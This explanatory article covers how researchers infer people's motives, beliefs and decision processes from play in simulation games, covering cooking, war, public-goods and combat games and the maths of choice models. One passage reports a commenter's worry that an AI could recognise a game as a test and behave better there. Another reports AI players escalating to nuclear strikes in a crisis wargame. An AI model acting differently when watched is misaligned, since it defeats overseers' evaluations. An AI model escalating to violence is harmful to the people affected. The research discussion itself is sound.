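# Training AI on human play in simulation games to learn why people choose as they do

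## What it means to learn reasons from play

Some researchers put people and learning systems into the same simulated world, record what the people do, and use the record to work out why they did it. The setting is a simulation game, a rule-governed virtual world in which a person's choices have consequences that the researcher can set and record. The game can be as simple as deciding how many coins to keep, or as complex as deciding where to send a few helicopters as a forest fire spreads. People often share it with an artificial partner, which means any computer-controlled player, whether it follows a script or learns. Most game-playing AI looks for winning moves, but this research studies what the person wants and believes, and how those wants and beliefs lead to a move. It has no single founding paper and draws on machine learning, cognitive science and experimental economics.

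The kitchen game in *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why the task is hard. It is a simplified version of the commercial game Overcooked, used to study altruism. Two chefs make onion soup for 60 seconds, each on one side of the kitchen. Each soup takes three onions and adds 10 points to the score of the chef who made it. The left-hand chef works close to the onions, while the right-hand chef has a long walk to fetch them. The left-hand chef can put an onion on a small bridge between the two sides for the other to take, but this takes time away from making soup.

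Suppose a player on the left does this and finishes the round with one soup fewer. The player may have acted out of kindness after noticing the other chef's long walk. They may expect repayment, perhaps because the two will swap sides in the next round. They may have misread the rules and think that the two scores are added together. Or they may have meant to go to the stove and made the move by mistake. The move alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because the onion lands on the same square in every case.

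A system that only copies moves would learn how often players in this position put an onion on the bridge. A system that only looks for the highest-scoring move would learn never to do it, and would hold no information about the player at all. As long as the game stays the same, copying is good enough for many purposes. The trouble starts when something changes:

| Why the player gave the onion | Last round, no swap to come | Someone explains that scores are separate | Twice as much time |
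|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Keeps giving | Keeps giving | Keeps giving |
| Expected repayment | Stops | Keeps giving | Keeps giving |
| Misread rule | Keeps giving | Stops | Keeps giving |
| Slip | Gives as rarely as before | Gives as rarely as before | Gives even less often |

A real player can be kind and also hope for something in return. Still, an artificial partner that counts on getting the onion in the last round will do well with a kind player, but won't get it from one who was only hoping for repayment.

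*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) demonstrates this in simulation, using programs as chefs. Each chef put a small negative weight, or none, on how well its partner did. The method estimated that weight separately from the chef's own rewards. By raising only that weight, the researchers could produce accurate play for chefs ranging from hostile to generous, although the training data included no generous chefs. The result shows that separating the two is useful, but not that it can be done as cleanly for people, since no programmer sets their weights.

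### Motives, beliefs and decision processes

From here on, a "reason" means whatever explains a choice. There are three kinds. A motive is what the player wants. A belief is what the player thinks is true about the rules, the state of the kitchen or the other chef. A decision process is how the player gets from motives and beliefs to a move.

Every move involves a motive, beliefs and an attempt to act on them, so each explanation of the onion move is a complete account of the player. The accounts differ in where the player departs from a well-informed chef who wants points and makes no mistakes. The kind player has a different motive. The player who hopes for repayment wants points and thinks the other chef may return the favor later. The player who misread the rules also wants points but has a false belief about how to get them. The player who slipped has an ordinary motive and ordinary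 beliefs but made a mistake at the keyboard.

The decision process includes slips and, more interestingly, habits, rules of thumb, how many steps ahead a person plans, and giving in to temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what this person values. The paper also describes a walker who takes the long way round to a vegetarian café. The walker may be avoiding a tempting donut shop on the short route, which is a fact about the decision process. Or the walker may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed, which is a false belief.

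When several explanations fit the same choices equally well, we can't tell from the choices alone which one is right. Economists have long faced this problem in the public-goods game. In its usual form, each of four players receives 20 units of money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit they put in. Many people contribute even though they would keep more money by not contributing.

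A player's gift in a public-goods game suggests that they care about the others, provided they understand that keeping the money would earn them more. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* (2015) states the principle that where the selfish choice is obvious and easy to understand, a player who does not take it must have some other motive. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tested whether players understand the selfish choice by having 616 participants in Lausanne first play one round with computers that chose at random. The participants knew that no other person could gain from what they gave, yet 82% gave something, and the average gift was 41% of the money. Only 25% later answered correctly that the contribution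 that earns a player the most does not depend on what the others contribute.

For most of these players, then, a false belief about the rules probably explains part of what looks like generosity. The decline in giving over nine rounds with real people also supports this. Giving fell by 3.6 percentage points a round when players saw only their own earnings, and by 1.9 when they saw only what the others had given. We would expect this pattern if players were still learning how the game pays. If they were altruists disappointed by the others, giving should have fallen faster when they saw what the others gave.

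Nobody has yet established how much of the giving comes from confusion and how much from kindness. Wang and colleagues (2024) gave players a stricter quiz first, found that only 2.5% to 4% of them then misunderstood the game, and concluded that confusion cannot explain cooperation. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of the players in one of those experiments still failed a question much like the one from Lausanne. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that the amount of confusion depends on whether the wording has players "give" to the pot or "take" from it, so a figure from one version of the game settles little. Kindness also remains a possible reason, since 40% of players chose fairness or the good of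 the group when Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked for their motive in the rounds with people.

### From recorded moves to a model of the player

The AI learns from trajectories, each a time-ordered record of the game states and moves in one play. In the kitchen game, a trajectory includes where each chef stood, what each was carrying, how many onions were in each pot, how much time was left, and what each chef did next.

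A researcher can estimate a player's policy from many trajectories. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. For example, when a player is holding an onion and the other chef calls for help, the player might take the onion to the bridge one time in five and to the stove otherwise. The policy fully describes what the player does without explaining why.

A reward function assigns each situation or outcome a number that represents how much the player values it. It is different from the score, which the game's designer sets. In the kitchen, the left-hand chef scores nothing for the other chef's soup, but a kind player's reward function might assign 10 to their own soup and 3 to the other chef's.

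Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the moves people made, adjusting its policy until it puts onions on the bridge in the same situations as they did and about as often. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the observed moves. If a player keeps handing over onions and losing points, it would search for reward values that make this sensible, and would probably assign some positive value to the other chef's soup.

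If someone rebuilds the kitchen and moves the bridge to another corner, the copied policy is based on situations that no longer occur. The reward function still assigns a value to the other chef's soup, and a planning program can use it to find the new way to the bridge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this as one reason to prefer a reward function to a copied policy. They also list cases where the machine has to do better than the people it learns from or where people need to read the result.

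A reward function covers only motives. To infer one from a trajectory, a method must assume something about the player's beliefs and decision process. Methods usually assume that the player knows the rules and mostly picks the option he or she values more. How reliably a player does this is called choice consistency. If a player wrongly believes that scores are pooled, the inferred reward function will wrongly show kindness. More data of the same kind does not fix this. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of a person's policy is not enough to recover the reward function without assumptions about how the person decides.

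### Playing well, predicting people, explaining people

The same trajectories can serve three different aims, and a system can succeed at one of them while failing at another.

A system meant to play well is judged by its score or the share of games it wins. Human trajectories are optional for training it, and the strongest chess programs can do without them. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) contrast the usual question in computer chess, "What move should be played?", with their own, "What move will a human play?" They tried to imitate weaker players by limiting how far ahead the chess engine Stockfish could search. The strongest version predicted even fairly weak players' moves better than the weakened versions did, and no version predicted people well. Their own model, Maia, was trained on human games and did much better. Each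 version of Maia was most accurate for players near the skill level it had trained on.

A model predicts people successfully if it matches what they did in held-out data, the part of the record that the researcher reserves for testing. This doesn't require understanding their reasons, at least when there is enough data. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review research on choices between pairs of gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs to learn from, theories by psychologists and economists mostly beat standard machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network with no built-in theory beat every existing theory. Ho and Griffiths expect such systems to have more difficulty in a related but different setting, where prediction depends on the causal principles behind the choices.

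An explanation of a player's move succeeds if it identifies the motive, belief or decision process that produced the move and correctly predicts what the player would do if that reason were different. Such explanations are often cognitive models, which are formal accounts of how a person reaches a decision that researchers can test against data. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network with this test in mind. Its input is the paths of simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places, and its predictions pass through separate slots for what the walker wants and which places the walker believes are open. When the researchers marked a place as closed in the belief slot, the network became less likely to predict a walk there. A comparison network with the same training labels, whose predictions bypassed those slots, was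 about as accurate, so accuracy alone would not have shown which network could predict the effect of a changed belief.

Doering and colleagues could check the contents of the slots because they had written the walkers' beliefs themselves. Records of real people don't include the beliefs behind their choices, so explanation is the hardest of the three aims to score. Prediction is still a necessary check on explanation, since an account of a player's reasons must be at least partly wrong if it predicts the wrong next move.

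### Why researchers use games

A survey would be cheaper, but Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preferences and constraints* that saying one always shares costs far less than giving up half a day's wages to do it. Records of everyday life show real choices, but circumstances may have forced them. Someone with nothing to spare cannot give, and someone who would rather not give may have to when a relative asks. A game can loosen such constraints and still attach money or points to the choice.

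Researchers also know the rules of the game because they wrote them. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* (2018) notes that experimenters can change one rule and observe how behaviour changes, and can measure exactly how much a person gives up to be generous. In the kitchen, a player who gives away an onion loses a few seconds of cooking. Researchers can also repeat a situation for hundreds of players with one thing changed, which is rarely possible in daily life. This allowed the Lausanne experiment to replace people with computers while keeping the payoffs the same.

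Mistakes in a game do no real harm, so researchers can study how people allocate fire engines without letting a forest burn. Carnegie Mellon University's *Decision-Making Games* include a spreading wildfire, patients who get worse while the player orders tests, and a company network under attack. Researchers there use such games to compare human play with cognitive models. Games can also reach far more people than a laboratory, although Salouhou, Dubourg and colleagues (2026), in *From Players to Participants*, find that video games built for large-scale research on cognition are still rare.

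A game can show why people choose as they do only if its designer includes situations in which different reasons lead to different moves. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* (2020) notes that few standard tasks allow researchers to infer several distinct motives behind the same behaviour. Researchers also disagree about whether people's choices in a game match their choices outside it.

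### Where the idea came from

Pisor and colleagues recount that economists began to design games for experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, at first to compare how people bargained with what economic theory predicted. Psychologists studied the same subject through protocol analysis, in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a problem and the researcher searches the transcript for the steps they took. AI researchers had long used records of human games to teach programs to play. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from around 2000, gave them a way to infer what a recorded player was trying to achieve.

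Economists may still write about preferences, psychologists about goals and machine-learning researchers about reward functions, but they often mean roughly the same thing.

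## How a platform is built: the world, the choice, the partner and the record

A platform for this kind of research has five parts: a world with rules, a choice in which different motives lead to different moves, a partner whose behaviour the researcher controls, a synchronised record of states, moves, timing and messages, and a way to pass that record to the learning system. If one of them fails, the researcher may be unable to tell whether a player was being kind or had misread a rule, even with thousands of games recorded.

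### The world and its rules

In 2021 Tao Gao, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), began building a war game for two players. Gao had been reading about the start of the First World War, when a government could mistake a neighbour's defensive railway building for preparation to attack. He wanted to find out why people escalate conflicts that neither side wants. He, Zhen Li of Zhejiang University and four colleagues report the experiments in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. Siyi Gong, one of the colleagues, gives the paper's title as *From Gestalt Boundary to Psychological Border* in a *Curriculum Vitae* (2026).

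The board is a grid. Each player has a base and sends out troops, which advance one square per round. Every occupied square brings in tax, which the game automatically turns into more troops. When opposing troops meet on a square they fight, and the larger force is more likely to win. The winners hold the square and the losers retreat. The players cannot send each other messages, so each can judge the other only by their troop movements.

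*Perceptual Gestalt at War* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the aim is to get rich and a long war makes both sides poorer, whereas in most war games one side's gain is the other's loss. Supplying troops takes more effort the further they are from home, and even the winner of a battle can lose many soldiers. The experiment depends on these rules because they make peace profitable, so an attack needs explaining. If the aim were to destroy the opponent, everyone would have a reason to attack, and researchers would learn nothing about the attacker from an attack.

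Players got into damaging wars even on a board of a single colour. They had trouble telling offensive moves from defensive ones, and were particularly likely to mistake defence for attack. When one player moved troops forward for protection, the other would see a threat and build up troops, which then looked threatening to the first player. Students of international relations call this a security dilemma. UCLA doesn't say how often players made such mistakes, so it is hard to judge how much of the fighting these mistakes explain.

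The researchers then changed only the look of the board, dividing the grid into two regions of different colours. They told players that the colours had no defensive value and no effect on rewards, and encouraged them to ignore the grouping. Players still treated the dividing line as a border, sending fewer troops across it and massing their defences along it. There were fewer battles and casualties, and peace lasted longer. In the version that Li and colleagues presented in 2024, the annihilation rate was 42% on plain boards and 20% on boards with colour groups. They compare the fighting on plain boards to a blitz and on grouped boards to trench warfare.

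A coloured line could restrain players in two ways. Each player might feel that squares of one colour belong together and stop at the edge, or each might hold back because they expect the other to do the same. An earlier report on the game, *Perceptual Grouping for War and Peace* (2022), found that the colours no longer limited war when the two players saw different groupings. If the colours worked on each player separately, both should still have stopped at their own line. The line therefore seems to work only if both players can see it and can expect each other to respect it. The colours also stopped limiting war when the researchers removed the rules that make war destructive, presumably because players then had less to gain from a truce.

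A program that assumes players always read each other correctly would infer that they like war when they only held a false belief about their neighbour. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, separate doubt about what an adversary wants or is able to do (mistrust) from a poor view of what the adversary did (misperception) and uncertainty about what the adversary believes (misunderstanding). Gao's players could watch the troops move, so their trouble was probably mistrust, with some misunderstanding if they failed to see how their own build-up looked to the other side. Hiding half the board would add misperception and make it harder to tell which of the three had caused a war.

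Another mistake in designing a world is to change two things at once. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of game worlds for testing groups of artificial agents, has two territory games with the same basic rules. In one, the players start in the open. In the other, they start in separate rooms, which suggest a fair division of the land, and they can break down the walls to invade. The walls are also a resource, and destroying one removes it permanently. If agents fought less in the version with rooms, the cause might be the hint about who owns what, or the loss of a resource when they break through. Gao's colours avoid this problem because they only hint at ownership.

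### A choice that separates fear from greed

Even when a game's rules are sound, a player's choice may not reveal the motive behind it. In one of the games at Carnegie Mellon University, the player searches a building for victims. Rescuing a lightly injured victim earns 10 points and rescuing a badly injured one earns 30, but the badly injured die after four minutes. A player who wants points will go to the badly injured first, and so will a player who wants everyone to survive, since the others can wait. If the researcher swapped the two rewards, a player who still went to the badly injured first would be spending time that could earn more points elsewhere.

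Fear and greed can likewise lead to the same move. A player in Gao's game who masses troops in the middle of the board may want the tax from the squares beyond, or may be content with the present squares and expect an attack. To tell which, a researcher could make the squares beyond the middle worthless to this player. The player would then have nothing to gain by crossing out of greed but as much reason to fear an attack as before, so one who still builds up troops or strikes first is probably afraid. The researcher could instead leave the taxes alone and bar the opponent's troops from crossing the middle, with both players aware of the rule. A frightened player could then relax, while a greedy one would still advance.

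Barring the opponent's troops also makes it safer to attack out of greed, though, because nobody needs to stay home and guard the base. Some people may attack who would not have attacked before. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) use a simple bargaining model to show that when the sides lose little by fighting and gain a large advantage by striking first, aggression by one side gives the other more reason to be aggressive. Under other conditions, it gives the other less reason. In their model, conflict does not always become rarer as the losses from it rise. A researcher who increases what players lose in a battle to deter greedy ones may therefore also change how everyone responds to a threat.

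Some experimenters build the whole game around one motive. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes a game for measuring attacks that come from fear. Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017), in *War or Peace?*, had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play a two-person version against one another, with real incentives. The Chinese and Japanese students made more pre-emptive attacks than the Americans, including against each other. Everyone had the same rules, so the difference must lie in the players or in what they thought of their opponents. Fear may not explain all of the difference, since a person who resents another country may strike to do harm. A version in which only one player can strike would help separate the two motives, because that player would have no attack to fear but could still strike out of spite.

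Another solution is to let players choose attack and defence separately. In *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe*, people decided how much to invest in competing with foreigners and how much to invest in defending against them, so the researcher doesn't have to work out whether a move is an attack, as they do in Gao's game. The best defence is to invest exactly what the foreigner invests in competing, so the two amounts should match if people judge each other correctly. A gap can mean that they misjudge each other, but it can also arise because cautious people judge the threat correctly and spend extra on defence. On average, people put slightly more into defence (5.44) than into competition (5.36), a tiny difference compared with the spread between individuals, which had a standard deviation of about 2.5.

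Researchers can vary the level of threat in a game. People in real conflicts often cooperate with their own side, but *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* points out that this could have several explanations. Laboratory team games allow a more direct test. In an ordinary group prisoner's dilemma, a player pays to help the other members. In an intergroup version, the same payment also causes losses to a rival group. Earlier experiments found more cooperation in the intergroup version, but adding a rival introduces both a threat and a chance to hurt someone. To isolate the effect of threat, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rival in the game.

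Describing a situation to people and asking what they would do is simpler than having them play it out, but it can miss behaviour that appears only in play. Li and Gao (2025) compared the two approaches in *Latent Hierarchical Perceptual Structure Bias Coalition Formation in the Strategy of Conflicts*, using a three-player version of the war game. The board had blocks of colour in nested groups, which placed two of the players closer to each other in the pattern than to the third. In play, those two were more likely to ally, and the third ended with the smallest territory. Other participants, who only looked at the board and answered questions about strategy, did not notice the third player's disadvantage and showed no preference for an ally.

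### A partner under control

When two people play each other, each one's behavior affects the other's. If one player advances out of nervousness and the other builds up forces in response, the researcher cannot say what either would have done against a calmer opponent. An artificial partner avoids this problem. If a researcher programmed one side of Gao's game only ever to defend, any person who took its moves for an attack would be known to be mistaken. With two human players, the researcher has to establish the intention behind each move before calling the other player's reading of it an error.

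*Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* deliberately varied the partner. Each participant played an attacker over many rounds against one of four computer defenders, with 40 people per defender. One defender kept to a fixed strategy, and another mixed its moves at random in the proportions that game theory recommends. The other two used a cognitive model to track the attacker, and one of these also adjusted the model's settings to the individual during the game. All participants earned 50 cents plus five cents per win, so differences in how they attacked the four defenders would come from the defenders. The study also randomly assigned people to read a story about either hacking a computer network or a physical attack with bombs, which guards against a result that holds only for one story.

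Even a fully scripted partner can produce misleading data if its timing is off. In *Spontaneous social coordination through visually grounded theory-of-mind in children's and adults' decision-making*, children aged five to seven and adults chose between goals while another agent was also choosing. The researchers told them they could pursue any goal. People tended to avoid the other agent's goal if the agent revealed it before they revealed their own or at the same moment, but not if they had revealed theirs first. A partner that reacts half a second too slowly could therefore make considerate people look stubborn, because they would commit first and then see no reason to give way.

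A partner can also influence what the player believes. In Carnegie Mellon's treasure-hunting game, the player picks one of two boxes while a program guards one of them. The program sometimes sends alerts about whether a box is guarded, and some are false. A researcher who knows which alerts were false can see how much each player trusts the program. Another Carnegie Mellon experiment uses the Overcooked kitchen and lets people choose between three types of partner, which suits its purpose of studying how much control people want over an AI teammate. The same design would be a poor way to find out how each type affects generosity, since people who pick an obedient partner may already differ from the rest.

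There is a further worry that people treat a program differently from a person, however well the program plays.

### Keeping the record in step

A move is hard to interpret without the situation in which the player made it, so the record has to include what each player could see as well as what counted towards the score. Gao's coloured boards show how easily a record can omit the cause of a choice. The colours play no part in the rules, so a log of everything the rules mention (troop positions, battles and wealth) might leave them out. In the data used to train a model, people on some boards would then stop halfway for no apparent reason.

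Timing needs the same care, because in an online game every player's computer has its own clock and signals take time to travel between them. Suppose the right-hand chef in the kitchen game calls for an onion and the left-hand chef puts one on the bridge a tenth of a second later. Nobody reacts that fast, so the left-hand chef must have decided before the call. If the two clocks differ by half a second, though, the log may make the onion look like a helpful response. In other cases, it may place the onion before the call that prompted it. A researcher can reduce the problem by timing every event on one central computer and separately recording when each event appeared on each player's screen.

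Messages belong on the same timeline as moves, because the meaning of a promise to send an onion depends on whether the other chef has already helped. In a game without messages, such as Gao's, players can communicate only through their moves, so a researcher should expect some moves to be signals. A player who marches troops up to a border and halts them may be doing so to show restraint. Waiting is also a move, and a log that records only key presses will miss it.

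A very large record of play can still contain only a few kinds of information. In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 7,907 hours of play from *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game. Their data pair each image of the game with the state of the player's controller, which has two joysticks and 12 buttons. There are about 1.7 billion images, or 60 for each second of play, enough to capture even brief slips on the controller. But the model learned only from images and controller inputs, so it had no access to what teammates said to one another.

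### When the data reach the learning system

Researchers can train a model after a study has ended or while people are still playing. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs afterward, for six days, on 57,661 finished recordings, so nothing the model learned could affect the people in them. Working this way also lets researchers correct faults in the log, set aside some players' data for testing and train a second model on exactly the same games. But if the model cannot distinguish between two motives, researchers can no longer put the players in a situation that would show which one applies, and that situation may never have come up in the recordings.

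A system that learns continuously can put that situation in front of the player. If the player's choices so far could come from either fear or greed, the program could make the next piece of land worthless and record what the player does. The cybersecurity defenders that tracked their attackers already used incoming data this way, but to win rather than to find out what the attackers wanted.

But if the partner keeps learning during play, researchers lose some control over it. By the fortieth round, an attacker faces a defender shaped by the attacker's own first 39 rounds, so two people assigned the same defender are playing different opponents. Some of what looks like a stable trait may then be a habit the player picked up from playing against the program. If the program keeps what it learned from one player when it moves to the next, people who join late also face a different partner from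 those who joined early. A compromise is to update the program only between sessions and record which version each person played.

### An experiment, a commercial game or something in between

A purpose-built experiment like Gao's gives the researcher control over every part, but it requires recruiting players, usually a few hundred at most. Putting the game online makes recruitment easier. Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* describes SIGNAL, an online wargame that anyone could join. Its designers, among them Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know whether adding tailored nuclear weapons makes players more likely to use nuclear arms. They recruited players through social media, mailing lists, campus events and paid online work, and some people came across the game by chance. The question was as narrow as in a laboratory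 experiment, but the designers had less control over who played.

Commercial games have far more players. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 100,000 games of *Bleeding Edge*, in which two teams of four collect power cells across a map and carry them to set places to score. The raw data are positions, health levels and button presses, so the researchers first had to define actions that mean something to a person. For each action, they set one condition for when it is possible and another for when the player has done it. Running from a healthy enemy, for example, is possible when the nearest enemy is within 2,100 distance units and has more than half its health. The player has done it when moving away from that enemy while within 3,500 units of it.

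The researchers then picked out the moments when a player could either fight or flee and counted what followed. If both were possible at 1,000 moments, and the player was fleeing 30 steps after 400 of them, the probability of flight at 30 steps is 0.4. They made such comparisons along three axes: from fighting to fleeing, from exploring the map to exploiting what is already at hand, and from playing alone to playing with or against others.

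For the fight-or-flight axis, they studied 123 people who had each played at least three games as the same character. They reduced each person's probabilities to 36 numbers and drew a map that places similar players close together. Everyone fled more than they fought, but some were clearly more willing to fight than others. This willingness shaped the map and the score did not, so people seem to have had styles of play that were not just different levels of skill.

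The model that Sharma and colleagues trained on human play did not reproduce this variety. It rarely completed the fighting tasks and behaved much the same from run to run. It also played mostly alone, while people often cooperated and competed with others.

The sameness is less surprising than it sounds, because the "AI players" on the map are 116 runs of a single model, with one game each, while the human map shows 123 different people. The solo play is more telling, since the model had learned only from team games. But the researchers let it play for only a minute at a time, starting from situations taken from human games, and that may be too short to join up with teammates.

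Neither result explains why anyone fought or fled. A player who runs from a healthy enemy may be afraid of losing, carrying power cells to a scoring point, or leading the enemy towards teammates. The researchers even count players as running away when they are heading for a power cell that lies in the other direction. Moving away is also easier than landing a blow, which may partly explain why everyone came out as more inclined to flee.

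Separating these explanations would require changing the game, for instance by removing the penalty for defeat, and seeing who still ran. A researcher with a finished log can only compare moments that happened to differ. They could compare players who carry cells with players who don't, but people choose when to pick up cells, and bold players may choose differently from timid ones. The large number of games makes the differences between players very reliable, but no easier to explain.

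In 2022 a start-up called Encultured AI proposed a way to combine a large number of participants with experimental control. It planned a platform for AI safety experiments behind a consumer product. Researchers would have access to the product's inner workings and could run experiments with its users, who would know about them. One use would be to test whether an AI system can align its values with a human's.

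The company first thought of paying people to take part. It wanted the work to be bearable, both for the participants' sake and to keep the pay low, and it then asked why it should not offer something people would want anyway. It compared six kinds of service:

| Service | Source of data | Tests of physical help | Can the company grow without losing sight of its goals? | Unlikely to alarm rival states? |
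|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Weak | Possible | Perhaps | Yes |
| Social media | Good | Not possible | Perhaps | Not really |
| Education | Good | Not possible | With more difficulty | Not really |
| Therapy | Difficult because of privacy | Not possible | Perhaps | Unclear |
| Healthcare | Difficult because of privacy | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Video games | Good | Possible in simulation | Yes | It depends on the game |

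Education did badly on growth because parents and governments, rather than students, usually pay for it. Healthcare fell just short of first place because privacy rules make its data hard to get. Video games ranked first because they can simulate bodies and physical surroundings, they attract large numbers of people, and players pay for what they enjoy. Encultured AI concluded that its income would depend on giving people something they value.

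A reader of the proposal doubted that last step, since a game company can also earn money by making its games addictive. That would also make the data less useful, because if people keep playing a game out of habit, their choices in it are a weaker guide to what they want.

When the company announced the game, it explained how the game could be used to test AI. If an experimental AI spoiled the game for everyone, by wrecking what players had built or changing the game's culture in ways they disliked, that would be a good reason not to release it into the real world. The company hoped eventually to challenge the leading laboratories to have their AI play in a way that people would come to endorse. One reader asked why the company needed a new game when it could put an AI into a popular one that is easy to modify, such as Minecraft. That would have removed the risk of the project failing simply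 because too few people liked the game.

A commenter on another copy of the announcement raised the more basic objection that members of the public would make no effort to hide from the AI that it was in a game. An AI of roughly human ability would work this out, and its behaviour in the game would no longer show how it would behave elsewhere. With a few expert players and tight controls, the AI might stay unaware, but there would be too little data to train on.

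An AI may behave better when it recognises a test, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify it by watching it play. This matters less for the study of people, who have always known that they are playing. But if the AI does behave differently in the game, the people playing with it are responding to a partner they would not meet outside.

Encultured AI's list of neglected research topics included boundaries, from skin and cell membranes to private land and taboo subjects. The company suspected that much of what people want from a safe AI is respect for such boundaries. Gao's experiments give this idea some support, because his players respected a border that no rule protected. He concludes that AI systems that negotiate on someone's behalf will need to account for the boundaries that matter to people, including those irrelevant to the payoffs, or they may cross one by accident.

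### People and language models in one game

Some newer platforms put language models into the game alongside people. Carnegie Mellon and the American Red Cross have built one, called C.O.R.A., to train disaster managers. Players distribute emergency shelter, food and specialist staff without knowing exactly when or where people will need them. The game combines human players with language models and with programs that learn by trial and error, and it can divide the work between people and AI in several ways. It has an obvious use in training, but using it to study why players choose as they do would require the same care as Gao's grid. A player who sends food to a small town instead of a nearby city may care about people whom others overlook, or may expect the storm to turn.

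Messages between players give a learning system more information, some of which it may misread. *Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy* (2026) describes machine players for the version of Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, in which players can write to each other. The machine players model how emotion and perception bias human opponents, and adapt their moves accordingly.

On a platform called Providence, a language model can act as the referee. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of a game about a zombie outbreak, in which people lead countries, negotiate and write their moves in their own words. The player, who led the United States, held back from a joint laboratory with Russia because he wanted full control of it. Free-form play like this can reveal many of the reasons behind people's choices, and a fixed menu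 of moves would not have offered him that choice. But an AI referee may judge the same move differently on another day, so the researcher no longer knows exactly which consequences the player faced. Having the referee judge each kind of move many times before the study would at least show how much its rulings vary.

When a language model takes the place of a player, the researcher also needs to know what drives its moves. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes three versions of a crisis between two nuclear powers, each played a few times with AI on both sides. The AI players avoided war in the first two versions, including the second, in which one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the organisers gave that side an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis escalated to nuclear strikes. An earlier study by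 Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of its simulations, but it gave the models a menu of moves as well as goals, while the new games used free text. There were too few runs to show which difference mattered. The organisers call for many more runs, with proper baselines and one change at a time. A person who plays against such a model reacts to its aggression. If one sentence in the model's instructions can produce that aggression, the researcher has to keep that sentence fixed and record it.

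## Inferring motives from moves

A log of moves contains no motives, so a researcher who wants to find them needs a rule that connects what players value with what they do. The rule has to leave room for inconsistency, because people often pick something other than the option they value most. Most researchers use this one:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Here a is one of the moves open to the player, P(a) is the probability of choosing it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The researcher calculates exp(β × value) for every available move and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β is choice consistency. When β is 0 the player chooses at random, and as β rises the player takes the most valued move more reliably. If one of two moves is worth a point more than the other, a player with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time and a player with β = 3 takes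 it 95% of the time.

Computer scientists call this rule softmax or Boltzmann rationality, and economists call it the multinomial logit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields and find the same formula with different explanations of why choices look random. Economists usually assume that the player always takes the best option but cares about something the researcher can't observe, such as a passing mood. Machine-learning researchers add a reward for varying one's moves, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify as a description of people. Another explanation that leads to the same formula is that it takes effort to find out what each option is worth, and the player saves some of that effort. A low β doesn't prove that a player is careless, because the player may have a motive that the researcher left out.

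To work backwards from moves to motives, the researcher lists some candidate motives, gives each a starting probability (the prior) and applies Bayes' rule:

P(motive | moves) ∝ P(moves | motive) × P(motive)

A motive becomes more probable to the extent that it made the observed moves likely.

### One sharing rate, several players

Suppose a player can keep an onion or share it. Keeping it gives the player 10 points, while sharing it gives the player 6 and the other chef 5. The player values an outcome at their own points plus w times the other chef's points, so a player with w = 0 doesn't care about the other chef's score and one with w = 1 cares about both scores equally. Over many rounds, the player shares 27% of the time.

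Keeping is worth 10 and sharing is worth 6 + 5w, so keeping leads by 4 − 5w. Under the choice rule, the sharing rate depends only on β times this lead, and a rate of 27% means the product is 1. For a selfish player (w = 0), the lead is 4, so β must be 0.25. If w = 0.6, the lead is 1 and β must be 1. If w = 0.7, the lead is 0.5 and β must be 2. Any pair of w and β with w = 0.8 − 0.2/β fits the same rate, including a mildly spiteful player with w = −0.2 and β = 0.2.

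More rounds of the same game won't help a researcher tell these players apart. All three explanations of their choices make the record equally probable, so a researcher who starts out thinking the explanations are equally likely will still think so after a thousand rounds, and one who starts out thinking selfish players are twice as common as kind ones will have no reason to change that estimate.

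If a player who shares loses 1 point instead of 4, that player gets 9 points and the other chef still gets 5.

| Player | w | β | Shares at a cost of 4 | Shares at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and erratic | 0 | 0.25 | 27% | 44% |
| Kind, fairly consistent | 0.6 | 1 | 27% | 88% |
| Kinder, more consistent | 0.7 | 2 | 27% | 99% |

If the player shares in nine of ten rounds at the lower cost, a researcher who began with equal odds should assign a probability of less than 1% to the selfish account, about 85% to the account with w = 0.6 and about 14% to the one with w = 0.7. With exact sharing rates at both costs, the researcher could solve for w and β directly.

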